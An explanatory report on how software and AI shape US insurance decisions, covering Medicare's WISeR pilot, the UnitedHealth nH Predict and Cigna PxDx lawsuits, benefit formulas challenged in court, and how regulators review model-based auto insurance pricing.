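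Other changes have coincided with the growth of AI. From 2024, federal rules barred Medicare Advantage plans from using stricter coverage criteria than traditional Medicare. In 2023 UnitedHealth announced that it would require approval for fewer services and exempt some doctors with good records. Insurers have hired contractors, moved staff and faced new pressure to control costs. If an insurer's denials rise after it buys a tool, no one can tell from the totals alone whether the tool or one of these other changes caused the rise. Comparing similar requests reviewed by the same insurer over the same period, some with the tool and some without, would help, but none of the published counts record whether software took part in a decision.

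### WISeR

Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorization, so a new programme called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) gives researchers a better comparison. It began on January 15, 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there must either ask a technology company for approval before providing any of 13 types of service, such as steroid injections for back pain, or have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. CMS encourages the companies to use AI and requires a qualified clinician to review every refusal.

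Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the use of these services in the six states with the rest of the country, before and after the programme started. In the first six months, steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5% relative to other states, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First* reports no real drop in services that CMS had planned to include but had postponed. This makes it more likely that the approval requirement caused the change. The effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first three months to about 9% in the next three, perhaps because doctors learned what to submit or the companies got faster.

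Neprash said that the researchers couldn't yet tell whether the care patients lost was wasteful or necessary. The study also can't show what AI contributed, because it compares a new approval requirement with no requirement, and an approval process run entirely by people might have had the same effect. An earlier prior authorization programme for non-emergency ambulance trips saved traditional Medicare about $650 million over four years, according to KFF.

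In Ohio, for example, AI may have had little to do with any fall. Internal records show that about a month before the launch, the contractor there, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained the records by suing the government, and reports that some features were still unfinished in April. While Innovaccer was approving everything, any fall in Ohio must have come from the trouble of applying, delays or doctors deciding not to ask. Similar problems occurred elsewhere. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes an Oklahoma rancher who spent ten hours driving to get one injection. He learned on his first trip that he now needed approval, and had to come back about a month later.

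Estimates of WISeR's savings will also need care. According to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, most of the spending that WISeR covers goes to skin substitutes, which are used to treat wounds, and rising prices have driven much of the growth. Medicare changed what it pays for these products nationwide in the same year, so spending on them could fall sharply even without WISeR.

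CMS had not released comprehensive figures on approvals and refusals by June 2026, when Rep. DelBene (2026) and other lawmakers asked for them state by state. Partial counts in records that EFF obtained show that two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix in Washington, refused more than it approved. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* summarises a Washington Post report that the contractor Cohere, in Texas, approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician had reviewed the rest. The physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that had failed at the first stage. They were not just signing refusals, though the figures don't show whether they corrected poor judgments or received better documents.

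CMS's payment method gives the contractors a reason to refuse requests. Under CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, a contractor can earn money for a refusal if the request doesn't meet Medicare's criteria and nobody overturns the decision on resubmission or appeal. The amount depends on what Medicare usually spends on the service. A contractor that wrongly refuses an injection can therefore still be paid if the patient gives up, unless CMS finds the mistake itself. CMS says it adjusts payments for quality, including accuracy, but EFF points out that low scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%, according to CMS's reporting guide.

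CMS has taken action against contractors mostly over delays and technical failures. In the first three months it asked at least four of the six contractors for information or a plan to correct problems, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. CMS's findings about Virtix concerned missed deadlines, not the accuracy of its AI, as the law firm Parker Poe notes in *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny* (2026). In a survey that Sen. Cantwell cites, hospitals in Washington said that refusals were often inconsistent with clinical criteria and lacked a clear rationale. Virtix says in *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* that most requests with the right documents get approval quickly, often the same day. Both accounts could be true if hospitals are failing to document their cases and Virtix isn't telling them what is missing.

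The people running the programme also disagree about who makes the decisions. A CMS spokesman said that clinicians oversee all AI decisions (PYMNTS, *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*). Cohere says that its technology only automates approvals and is "never used to deny care" (HEALTH CARE un-covered, *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*). An engineer claims that CMS employees make the final decisions and suggests that the technology plays little part (Think Global Health, *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*). When Think Global Health asked the contractors about refusals, Humata in Oklahoma and Cohere in Texas both referred it to CMS. A patient in Texas whose injection Medicare refused couldn't tell from these accounts whether to ask a contractor's clinician or a government employee for the reason.

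## What lawsuits reveal about who made a decision

A patient who cannot find out who refused her care can sue, and a court can then order the insurer to hand over documents, name its staff and send people to answer questions under oath. One of the fullest public records of this kind comes from *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a federal case in Minnesota in which patients and their families have argued since November 2023 that software, not doctors, ended their nursing home coverage.

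No court has decided whether the plaintiffs are right. Georgetown Law's list of filings, which runs to September 18, 2026, shows no trial, no summary judgment and no ruling on class certification, the permission to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The record consists mostly of unproven allegations and of sworn declarations from UnitedHealth's side that no jury has weighed. So far, the judges have ruled on which claims can go ahead and which evidence the company must produce.

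### Two accounts of nH Predict

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth handed its duty to evaluate claims to nH Predict, the forecasting tool of its subsidiary naviHealth. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports their claim that coverage denials left them with bills of up to $70,000 for continuing care. Citing STAT's reporting, the plaintiffs also allege that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the forecasts. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, STAT found internal documents in which managers told clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days projected.

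For a patient forecast to stay 16.6 days, 1% is four hours, so the target presumably applied to averages over many patients. An employee who let one patient stay three days longer would then need others to leave earlier.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) cites sworn declarations by Allysia Druga and Andrea Vogler in support of the company's account. In this account, nH Predict uses the records of similar past patients to estimate how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, how much she will recover and what help she will need at home. About 2,000 care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists who work with patients and facilities, use the forecast to plan her discharge and to help choose the date of the next check on whether she still qualifies for coverage. At that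 check, a coordinator can approve a longer stay or refer the case to a medical director, but cannot deny coverage. Only the medical directors, of whom there are about 122, can deny coverage, after reviewing the patient's clinical information against Medicare's criteria. According to the declarations, they do not rely on nH Predict when they do so.

Druga also swore that coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization in May 2023. If that is true, the tool cannot be the reason naviHealth refused so many nursing home admissions in June 2024, the month the inspector general studied, though other software might have contributed.

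In September 2026, UnitedHealth Group again denied the allegation of delegation in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), but admitted some of the surrounding facts. Gene Lokken, a Wisconsin man who has since died, entered hospital in May 2022, and his records show a broken leg and ankle. He had physical therapy in early July, and his plan did not cover the services he received after the denial.

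Much of both accounts could be true. Suppose a forecast of 16.6 days leads a coordinator to schedule her check for day 15, and a length-of-stay target makes her more inclined to refer the case than to approve more time. A medical director who never looks at the forecast might then end coverage on day 17. If the forecast had been 25 days, perhaps nobody would have raised the question until day 23. The director made the decision, but the forecast helped determine its timing.

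Frances Walter's case is harder to reconcile with the company's account, because a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate shortly before her coverage ended. But Walter had a different insurer and is not a plaintiff, and her case alone does not establish a general practice.

### A promise about who decides

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota partly granted UnitedHealth's request to dismiss the case (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). He dismissed most of the claims because federal law overrides state-law claims that would make a court apply Medicare's own standards. He allowed two claims to proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied duty to carry out a contract in good faith.

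The claims survived because the plan's Evidence of Coverage, the document that sets out what members are entitled to, says that clinical services staff and physicians make the decisions about members' care. Judge Tunheim reasoned that he could compare this statement with what UnitedHealth did without interpreting Medicare law (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025).

UnitedHealth Group asked Tunheim to reconsider. In its *Letter from Defendants* (2025), the company argued that the sentence follows the wording of a Medicare regulation, so enforcing it would still mean enforcing Medicare law. Tunheim refused in June 2025 but limited the surviving claims to breaches of the document's terms.

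This makes the case much narrower than the public argument about AI denials. The outcome depends on whether clinical staff and physicians made the denials, not on whether the denials were medically correct. The court will not decide whether Lokken needed more therapy or whether nH Predict forecasts accurately. The complaint's best-known figure, an error rate of about 90% that comes from successful appeals, would not settle the case even if it measured errors properly.

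The promise is also open to interpretation. It does not mention software, so it does not bar staff from considering forecasts, and a care coordinator might well count as "clinical services staff". If a physician reads the chart, considers the forecast and denies coverage, UnitedHealth has a good argument that it kept its word, but if she signs without reading anything, it is hard to say that she made a decision. The hardest cases will fall in between, such as when a physician reads only a summary that a coordinator wrote with the forecast in mind.

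The plaintiffs also rely on a promise that the insurer will give members a written statement listing all the grounds for a denial. UnitedHealth Group replies that the plaintiffs have not identified such a term, and that its documents promise only a statement explaining the denial. On the plaintiffs' reading, if a forecast influenced the denial, omitting it from the letter would itself be a breach, even if a physician had made the decision. They would still have to prove that the forecast had that influence, which the company denies under oath.

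If the promise was broken, the court will have to put a dollar value on the breach. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their plans because they would not have paid as much had they known that software would replace the promised review. This treats human review as part of what members bought. It avoids arguing about each patient's medical needs, but an overpayment is hard to identify for the many Medicare Advantage members who pay no premium beyond the one that everyone in Medicare pays. The plaintiffs have also proposed measuring the losses caused by the breach itself.

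UnitedHealth wants to answer the premium theory with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from suing over a price that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs objected that the company had known of their theory for more than two years, but the court allowed it to add the defence on September 1, 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). The ruling does not decide whether the defence is correct.

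### What UnitedHealth must produce

By February 2026, UnitedHealth had handed over more than 5,500 documents in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side obtains evidence from the other. It objected to many of the plaintiffs' remaining requests. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins reviewed the disputed requests on March 9 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026).

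| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | It need not produce |
|---|---|---|
| A. Claims policies | Policies and training for nursing facility claims since 2017; documents discussing or analysing nH Predict | Policies for rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals; documents on compliance with general medical standards |
| B. Development of nH Predict | Design goals, expected benefits, how it works, whether it was meant to supplant physicians; the developers' names | Data, rules, source code and the medical guidelines behind the tool |
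| C. Purchase of naviHealth | Documents on buying it to handle care after hospital stays, and on projected savings | The companies' general value, revenue and profits |
| D. Investigations | Documents on government investigations of nH Predict or other AI in claims for care after hospital stays | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| E. Staff incentives | Evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors involved | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
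| F. Internal oversight | The AI Review Board's records on nH Predict; its members' names | – |
| G. People involved in denials | Names and contact details of those who dealt with 300 patients; names of everyone who trained staff to use nH Predict | Names for every patient, which would run to thousands of employees |

The staff incentives may be the most useful of these. UnitedHealth had offered evidence that it did not pay medical directors by how many requests they denied. It argued that the coordinators' targets were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny anything. Elkins called the documents about coordinators directly relevant. If managers did judge coordinators by how closely stays matched the forecast, the forecast could affect coverage without any medical director seeing it.

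Elkins's order reaches one factual conclusion in the company's favour, that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term care hospitals. She accepted this when deciding which documents were relevant, because Druga had sworn to it and the plaintiffs offered no evidence against it. She did not decide whether the tool makes coverage decisions in nursing facilities, since that is the central dispute in the case.

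The judge refused to order disclosure of the source code because the plaintiffs had not shown that it mattered to a claim about a broken promise. She did not rule that the code was a trade secret. Even if it were one, a federal judge could order the company to disclose it and limit who may see it, for example to the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts.

Without the code and data, the plaintiffs' expert cannot rerun the model on Lokken's file with a corrected walking score, or check whether it underestimates stays for people who live alone. That would be a serious loss in a case about the model's accuracy, but these plaintiffs mostly need to know what the staff did with its forecast. A printout of the forecast and a record of who opened it would help them more than the formula.

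Elkins gave UnitedHealth three weeks to comply. The company then got until April 29, according to InsuranceNewsNet, and *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (Elkins, 2026) briefly extended the deadline again.

### Whom the lawyers can question

The plaintiffs have to establish nH Predict's role through testimony from people who each know part of it. The medical director can describe her own review, and the coordinator can explain why she chose a particular day for the check and why she referred the case instead of approving it. The trainers know what they taught staff to do when a patient passed her forecast date. The developers can explain what they built the tool to achieve, and members of the AI Review Board can say what they asked about it and what they changed.

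None of these witnesses can stand in for the others. A developer who sincerely meant the tool for discharge planning may not know how a manager in another state used it. The federal rules also limit each side to ten depositions unless the judge or the other side agrees to more, so the lawyers cannot question everyone who handled 300 cases.

One of the ten depositions can be of UnitedHealth itself, through a representative, on subjects the plaintiffs list in a notice. This matters for facts that no single employee knew, such as how many patients stayed past the forecast and what happened to them. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the parties until September 28, 2026 to send such notices and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027, five and a half years after Lokken broke his leg. The court began moving some of these dates in September.

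Testimony will contain little detail years after the event, so the lawyers will also look for patterns in the records. Suppose, to use invented figures, that coverage ended within a day of the forecast date for 200 of the 300 patients. Some clustering would be expected under the company's own account, however damning it looks. If coordinators use the forecast to schedule their checks, and coverage ends only after a check, denials will cluster around the forecast date even if every medical director reads every chart carefully.

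The lawyers would learn more by comparing patients in similar condition who received different forecasts from the tool. If patients with a forecast of 16 days were much more likely to lose coverage in their third week than similar patients with a forecast of 25, then the forecast was affecting decisions. The records might also show at which step. If coordinators referred the patients with shorter forecasts more often, that would point to the targets. It would contradict the sworn account if medical directors also denied a larger share of those patients' referred cases.

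A similar case against Humana is going through a federal court in Kentucky. The plaintiffs, who include the estate of JoAnne Barrows, allege that Humana also used nH Predict in place of doctors. Humana's *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025) responds to that allegation, and the company has said publicly that only physician medical directors make adverse decisions. Evidence about the tool's design could be relevant to both cases, but evidence about how one insurer used it probably won't apply to the other, because two insurers can buy the same forecast and give their staff different instructions.

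### Cigna and 1.2 seconds

The software at issue in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a federal case in California, is easy to understand. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the diagnosis is on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for that procedure, the claim can be paid. If not, the system flags it for denial. An employee could explain any result in one sentence, such as "we don't cover a vitamin D test for this diagnosis".

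The dispute is over whether Cigna's doctors reviewed claims before denying them. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica reported that company doctors signed off denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to deal with 50 claims. Internal documents showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

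At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. Five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full-time for the two months. These are reported figures, and no court has made a finding about them. An average also doesn't show how long any one patient's claim took, but if many claims were reviewed carefully, the rest must have taken almost no time.

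Cigna denies that PxDx is an algorithm or uses AI. It describes the system as simple sorting technology for common, inexpensive procedures, and says the system checks claims only after patients are treated, so nobody is refused care. A fixed procedure for comparing codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but whether a doctor reviewed the claims doesn't depend on what PxDx is called.

The plaintiffs' argument is close to the one in Lokken, although their employer health plans come under a different federal law from Medicare Advantage. According to the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), they allege that PxDx contradicts plan terms promising that a medical director will review medical necessity, and that Cigna broke a California law requiring a competent licensed physician to do the review.

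Cigna's best defence may be that doctors exercised their judgment before the claims came in. If physicians had already decided that a certain test is never useful for a certain diagnosis, a second doctor reading each chart might only repeat their conclusion 300,000 times. This defence is reasonable for a plain exclusion, such as a cosmetic procedure. It is weaker when the policy depends on medical necessity, because the patient may have a second condition that justifies the test but that her doctor's office left off the claim form. It also does not address the contract argument, because it is hard to argue that a list written by other doctors fulfils a promise of review by a medical director.

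Part of the case survived the motion to dismiss. Judge Dale Drozd's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of April 29 set deadlines of October 15, 2026 for the plaintiffs to seek class certification, December 23 for Cigna to oppose it, and February 2027 for the plaintiffs to reply. Until the court rules on certification, the plaintiffs represent only themselves, not everyone affected by the 300,000 denials.

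### Formulas that had to be explained in court

UnitedHealth claims in Lokken that physicians make the decisions, which helps keep the formula out of the case. When an organisation admits that a decision came from a formula, someone has to explain the formula.

Until 2016, state nurses in Arkansas used their own judgment to set how many hours of home care a disabled person received. The state then adopted a new assessment, and an algorithm used the answers to sort people into groups, each with a set number of hours. Colin Lecher reports in The Verge's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018) that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of help a week to 32. When her lawyer, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas, asked about such cuts, nurses told him that the computer had made the decision.

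That answer left the state with no reviewer to put forward, so the litigation turned to the algorithm. De Liban and his colleagues learned that the software did not properly account for diabetes, and that it handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which mostly reduced people's hours. These mistakes were found because the lawsuit forced someone to check the software's steps against what the system was supposed to do. A nurse could not have found either one by asking a patient more questions.

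In 2018 a state judge ruled for the plaintiffs and blocked the method because the state had not given the public proper notice before adopting it, not because of the errors. An organisation can therefore lose the use of a formula because of how it introduced it, and correcting the formula would not fix that.

Idaho used a formula to set budgets for people with developmental disabilities, and when their budgets fell, the state tried to keep the formula secret by calling it a trade secret. Lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union sued and obtained the formula. Their experts found that the state had built it on badly flawed data, and in 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula was unconstitutionally arbitrary. The Idaho court needed the formula to decide the case, whereas Elkins concluded that the Lokken court did not.

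Colossus, a program that many car insurers have used to value injury claims, falls between these examples. The insurer first "tunes" the program with its own past settlements. An adjuster, the employee who settles claims, then enters the person's injuries and treatment, and the program returns a settlement range. The adjuster negotiates with the claimant, but whoever picked the past settlements also affects every offer she makes using the program.

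Suppose an insurer bases its offers for a neck injury on 100 past settlements, which averaged $20,000. If it leaves out the ten largest, which averaged $60,000, the average falls to about $15,600. Its offers could then fall by more than a fifth without any adjuster changing her mind about a claim. *Low Ball* (Romano and Hunter, 2012), a report for the Consumer Federation of America, alleges that insurers could manipulate Colossus, a program for valuing injury claims, in ways like this. Romano had worked on Colossus at Allstate. In 2010 Allstate agreed to pay $10 million after a multistate investigation in which regulators criticised it for tuning the program inconsistently across its regions.

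An adjuster questioned in such a case will truthfully say that she considered the file and made an offer within the range. To find out why the range was low, the lawyer also has to question whoever chose the past settlements.

### The clinician as witness

When a patient sues over treatment, the witness is usually the clinician who provided it, even if software gave advice. A malpractice case depends on whether the clinician acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have in the same situation. She examined the patient and holds the licence, and the law treats the software's output as one piece of information she had to weigh. If the patient's blood pressure was collapsing in front of her, she cannot excuse missing sepsis by saying that no alert appeared.

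*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) argued that this rule encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. A doctor who follows standard practice is relatively safe from liability, even when unusual advice from an AI would have been better. The experiments with mock jurors suggest that jurors may be less predictable, since they were more willing to blame a doctor for missing something when an AI had spotted it.

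Her testimony can establish what she saw, what she concluded and why she did or didn't order the test. Hospital record systems log who opened which part of a chart and when, and lawyers can compare those logs with her memory. But she usually can't explain why no alert appeared. She didn't choose the threshold, probably doesn't know how many cases it misses, and may not know whether the hospital tested the model on its own patients. A nurse at the Michigan hospital could have testified honestly without being able to explain why the first Epic model missed sepsis cases.

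The patient's lawyer therefore has to extend the case to the committee that approved the tool, the staff who set the threshold and the vendor. A patient can sue a hospital for its own negligence in choosing or running its systems. Suing the vendor is harder, partly because courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. If it does, the maker is easier to hold liable for a defect. Contracts can also shift the cost of a lawsuit from the vendor to the hospital.

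Courts do allow some claims against software companies to continue, as a federal appeals court did in *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022). A patient had suffered brain damage after an operation, and the plaintiff alleged that the hospital's ordering software had delayed the oxygen monitoring that clinicians meant to start at once. The alleged defect was a default setting on a screen, which is much easier to show a jury than a flaw in a predictive model.

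There is little case law on predictive models themselves. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, found only about 50 court decisions about physical injuries connected with software, most involving older kinds of software. Someone who sues over a sepsis score today can't rely on settled answers about which of these people should pay.

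### Liability for a defective process

A denial that nobody reviewed is also hard to challenge under ordinary insurance law. In many states, a customer who accuses an insurer of bad faith has to show that it had no reasonable basis for refusing to pay. If the claim was "fairly debatable", the insurer usually wins. The need for daily skilled care is often debatable, so an insurer could deny a nursing home claim without reading the chart and have its lawyers find a reasonable basis afterwards.

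Daniel Schwarcz, an insurance law scholar at the University of Minnesota, argues that insurers should be liable for "procedural bad faith" when their process for deciding claims is defective. A customer would base her case on what the insurer did, or failed to do, before denying her claim. In the Cigna case, she would cite the denial of claims in batches and the average of 1.2 seconds spent on each. She would not need the source code or an expert to explain the model, because the fault would be the lack of review.

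Washington's supreme court held in *Coventry Associates v. American States* (1998) that a customer can sue over a bad-faith investigation even if the policy turns out not to cover the loss. Arizona's supreme court held in *Zilisch v. State Farm* (2000) that an insurer that handles a claim unreasonably can be acting in bad faith even if the claim was fairly debatable.

The approach suits automated decisions because it puts the burden on the party that controls the records. A patient would struggle to prove what would have happened if a doctor had read her chart, but the insurer can easily record that a doctor read it. If the insurer risked damages for every unread file, it would have a reason to pay for real reviews or stop promising them.

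One objection is that a bad process may cause no loss. If a careful physician would have denied the same claim, the patient is no worse off financially, and compensating her makes other customers pay for a formality. The Washington court addressed this by requiring customers to prove that a poor investigation harmed them. But that brings back much of the difficulty the approach is meant to avoid, unless the law sets a fixed penalty for a missing review or, as the Lokken plaintiffs propose, treats the review as something the customer paid for.

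Insurers could also respond by making reviews look more thorough in their records. A company worried about logs showing 1.2-second reviews could have its software keep each file open for five minutes and have the doctor tick a box saying that she read it. A jury would then see a log that suggests careful review. But a false log is also dangerous for the insurer, because lawyers can ask the doctor under oath what she did during those five minutes.

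A stronger objection applies where software is more accurate than the people who check it. A reviewer can then add more errors than she removes, as in the example of 1,000 recommendations, and an insurer should not have to pay for reviews that make its decisions worse. Where the law allows software to decide, this is a reason to tell customers so openly. It does not justify promising them a physician and not providing one.

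The largest practical obstacle is that many patients could not use such a claim. Federal law overrides most state bad-faith claims about Medicare Advantage and about the employer health plans that cover most working-age Americans with private insurance. Tunheim dismissed the Lokken plaintiffs' claim for insurance bad faith. Unless Congress changes those laws, procedural bad faith would mainly help people with claims on car, home or disability policies, and some who buy their own health insurance.

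## How insurance prices set by models are explained and checked

Software sets a driver's premium by applying a formula that the insurer's actuaries built and a state regulator may have reviewed. Nobody considers her price individually, so if she objects to it, she has no medical director or adjuster to question.

### How a premium is built

An actuary starts from the expected loss, the average amount the insurer expects to pay in claims for one car over the year. Rating factors then raise or lower this amount for characteristics such as area and driving record, and the insurer adds its expenses and profit. The whole set of rates and rules is called a tariff. An invented one might price the 80-year-old woman's renewal like this:

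| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims: 5 per 100 cars a year, $10,000 each | 0.05 × $10,000 | $500.00 |
| Her area | × 1.20 | $600.00 |
| Her age | × 1.10 | $660.00 |
| No recent accidents | × 0.90 | $594.00 |
| Fixed expenses | + $60 | $654.00 |
| Commission, taxes and profit (20% of the premium) | ÷ 0.80 | $817.50 |

A regulator can check each line against the insurer's records. If otherwise similar drivers in her area cost only 10% more than average, the area factor should be 1.10 and her premium about $756. The comparison needs otherwise similar drivers because young drivers, for example, may be concentrated in cities. Actuaries usually estimate all the factors together in a regression to avoid charging for the same risk twice.

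An insurer might also want to charge more to customers who are unlikely to leave, a practice called price optimization. An extra 5% would add about $41 to her premium, although her expected claims had not changed. The news organisation The Markup (2022) reported that nearly every state bars car insurers from setting rates on anything but risk, and that regulators in 18 states and Washington, D.C. had explicitly declared price optimization illegal.

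If the 5% had its own line in the tariff, a regulator would notice it at once. But the insurer could choose an area factor of 1.25 where its data support 1.20, in places where few people compare prices, and the tariff would look normal. To catch this, the regulator needs to see both the factors the data indicated and the ones the insurer selected.

### When a tree ensemble sets the price

Insurers use tree ensembles because these models can find combinations of factors that a model treating each factor separately would miss. A long commute might matter a lot for drivers with a recent accident and very little for everyone else. An actuary can add such a combination to a regression, but only if she thinks of it.

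If an ensemble replaces the whole tariff, there is no longer a single area factor, such as 1.20, that anyone could compare with claims records. Living in the same area might add 30% to one driver's price and nothing to another's.

An insurer can also keep the readable tariff and add a line for a score calculated by an ensemble. Suppose the line is "insurance score: × 1.25", applied before expenses. Her premium then rises from $817.50 to about $1,003. The new line is as easy to read as the others, but the model that produced the 1.25 is harder to explain. It may combine dozens of details from her credit history and belong to another company.

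### What insurers file with the states

Because an insurer must charge its filed rates, most human oversight happens before anyone asks for a quote. Some states must approve rates before insurers use them, while others review them afterwards. State regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Its *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) lists what a regulator may need to see when a car or home insurer uses a tree ensemble. The list is guidance, and each state decides what to require.

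Under this guidance, the insurer should identify its data, its inputs and the number of trees. It should show how well the model predicts claims held back from training, and justify any significant difference between the model's indicated prices and those the insurer selected. It should also plot each input's relationship with predicted losses and give a rational explanation for that relationship. Shapley values are one accepted method for producing these plots.

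Insurers and their allies had resisted this kind of demand while the NAIC was writing its original paper on predictive models. R Street, a think tank, objected that causes are notoriously hard to prove and such a standard could make modelling untenable. NAMIC, a trade association for insurers, argued that no law required insurers to show causes or give intuitive explanations for their rating factors. The 2022 guidance accepts that proving causation is "neither practical nor expected".

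That concession is sensible, but the remaining test is weak because an actuary can think of a rational explanation for almost any pattern. If people with more credit cards had fewer accidents, she could say they are well organised, or overstretched if they had more accidents.

The insurer should also document the model in enough detail for a regulator to reproduce the price for any possible customer, and demonstrate this with 5 to 10 sample records. It can file either diagrams of all the model's trees or a table of every possible combination of characteristics. With ten characteristics that each have five values, the table would have almost 10 million rows. A regulator could use it to check that the insurer charges its filed rates, but nobody could read through it to judge whether the prices are fair.

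States that need help can ask the NAIC's staff for a technical review of a model. Some states sign up only as a precaution, for instance in case their modelling expert resigns. In a June 2025 draft manual, NAIC (2025) proposed to concentrate on the 20 largest insurance groups and on vendors operating in at least ten states, and to accept no more than two new models a month from any one state. The staff do not recommend accepting or rejecting a model, and they do not analyse whether it puts one race at a disadvantage. Their reports are confidential, so customers cannot find out what the staff thought of the models that set their prices.

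Insurers have a fair reason to want some secrecy, since a competitor could copy a model from a public filing. But according to the NAIC's guidance, even regulators can readily get only the output of credit and telematics models, not the inputs. Telematics is data about how someone drives, collected by a phone or a device in the car. Regulators have also complained, according to Mondaq, that they can't get information about a vendor's model from an insurer that doesn't have it.

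The NAIC has therefore been drafting rules for vendors since 2025. The American Council of Life Insurers argues in *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure* (Gyger and Bayerle, 2026) that a compulsory framework is unnecessary because the NAIC's existing bulletin on AI already covers vendors. But that bulletin is addressed to insurers, so it does little to help a regulator when the insurer cannot get the information. By March 2026 the NAIC's working group was considering comments that might lead it to register fewer vendors, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026). In a further draft that July, the NAIC (2026) proposed a registry showing which insurers buy which models and said vendors should give regulators documentation, test results and change logs on request.

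Once a regulator has accepted a model, mistakes about individual customers are discovered mainly when a customer complains. The guidance tells regulators to find out how customers can verify their data and correct errors. It also warns about details that an insurer records when someone first buys a policy and may never update, such as a past lapse in coverage. A driver might still be paying a higher premium for a lapse ten years later because she does not know that the insurer still has it on record.

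A driver may not know that data about her driving exist. In January 2025 the Texas attorney general sued Allstate and its data subsidiary Arity, alleging that they had secretly collected people's driving data through phone apps and that insurers had used the data to set prices. Arity said that it collects data with consent and complies with the law.

### Allstate's Maryland plan

Outsiders can rarely check an insurer's prices because they cannot see what individual customers would pay. The Markup (2020) found an exception in Maryland's public records, a pricing plan that Allstate filed in 2013 and later supplemented with details of 92,792 policies. For each policy, the file listed the customer's current six-month premium, the premium calculated using a new risk model, and the premium Allstate proposed to charge.

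Allstate said it wanted to move customers towards the new prices without extreme changes that might make them leave. It decided how quickly to move each customer using "retention models", which predict how a customer will react to a price change. The resulting table of individual factors was 1,101 pages long.

The Markup compared the three premiums and grouped the policies by how much Allstate proposed to change them. According to Allstate's risk model, more than half of the customers were paying too much, but none of them would have received a discount of more than half a percent. For these customers, the median difference between the current and indicated premiums was $150.04, and the median discount was $1.92. At that pace, a customer overpaying by $150 would need about 39 years to reach the indicated premium. One man was paying $6,149.75 when the risk model indicated $1,795.52, and Allstate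 proposed to lower his premium by $5.83.

Another 45.5% of customers would have had increases of up to about 5%, and the remaining 2% increases of 9.5% to 20%. Reporters trained a simple decision tree on four-fifths of the policies to find what separated the groups, then tested it on the rest. It correctly identified 356 of the 366 customers facing a large increase and wrongly included only seven others. The most important factor was how much the customer was already paying.

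For example, two 32-year-old men in the same county both needed an increase of about 22% to reach their indicated premiums. The one paying $814.48 would have paid 4.8% more, and the one paying $2,617.42 would have paid 20% more. The Markup concluded that Allstate had in effect built a "suckers list" of big spenders. But the man with the 20% increase would still have paid slightly less than his indicated premium, so he was not overcharged by Allstate's estimate of his risk. The much larger group whom Allstate considered overcharged and proposed to keep overcharging is better evidence of unfair pricing.

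Large increases were also more common among customers in areas where more than three-quarters of residents were not white. The file did not record anyone's race, so this finding is about neighbourhoods.

Allstate called the reporting inaccurate and misleading because the company had never used the plan. Maryland's regulators had rejected it as unfairly discriminatory, which supports human review of filings. The Markup acknowledged that its results might not apply elsewhere, but found retention models in Allstate's current pricing in at least ten states. In a letter to Georgia's regulators, Allstate denied that a later version of the method was price optimization. It said it used only variables that regulators had already approved, and that the changes did not raise its total revenue.

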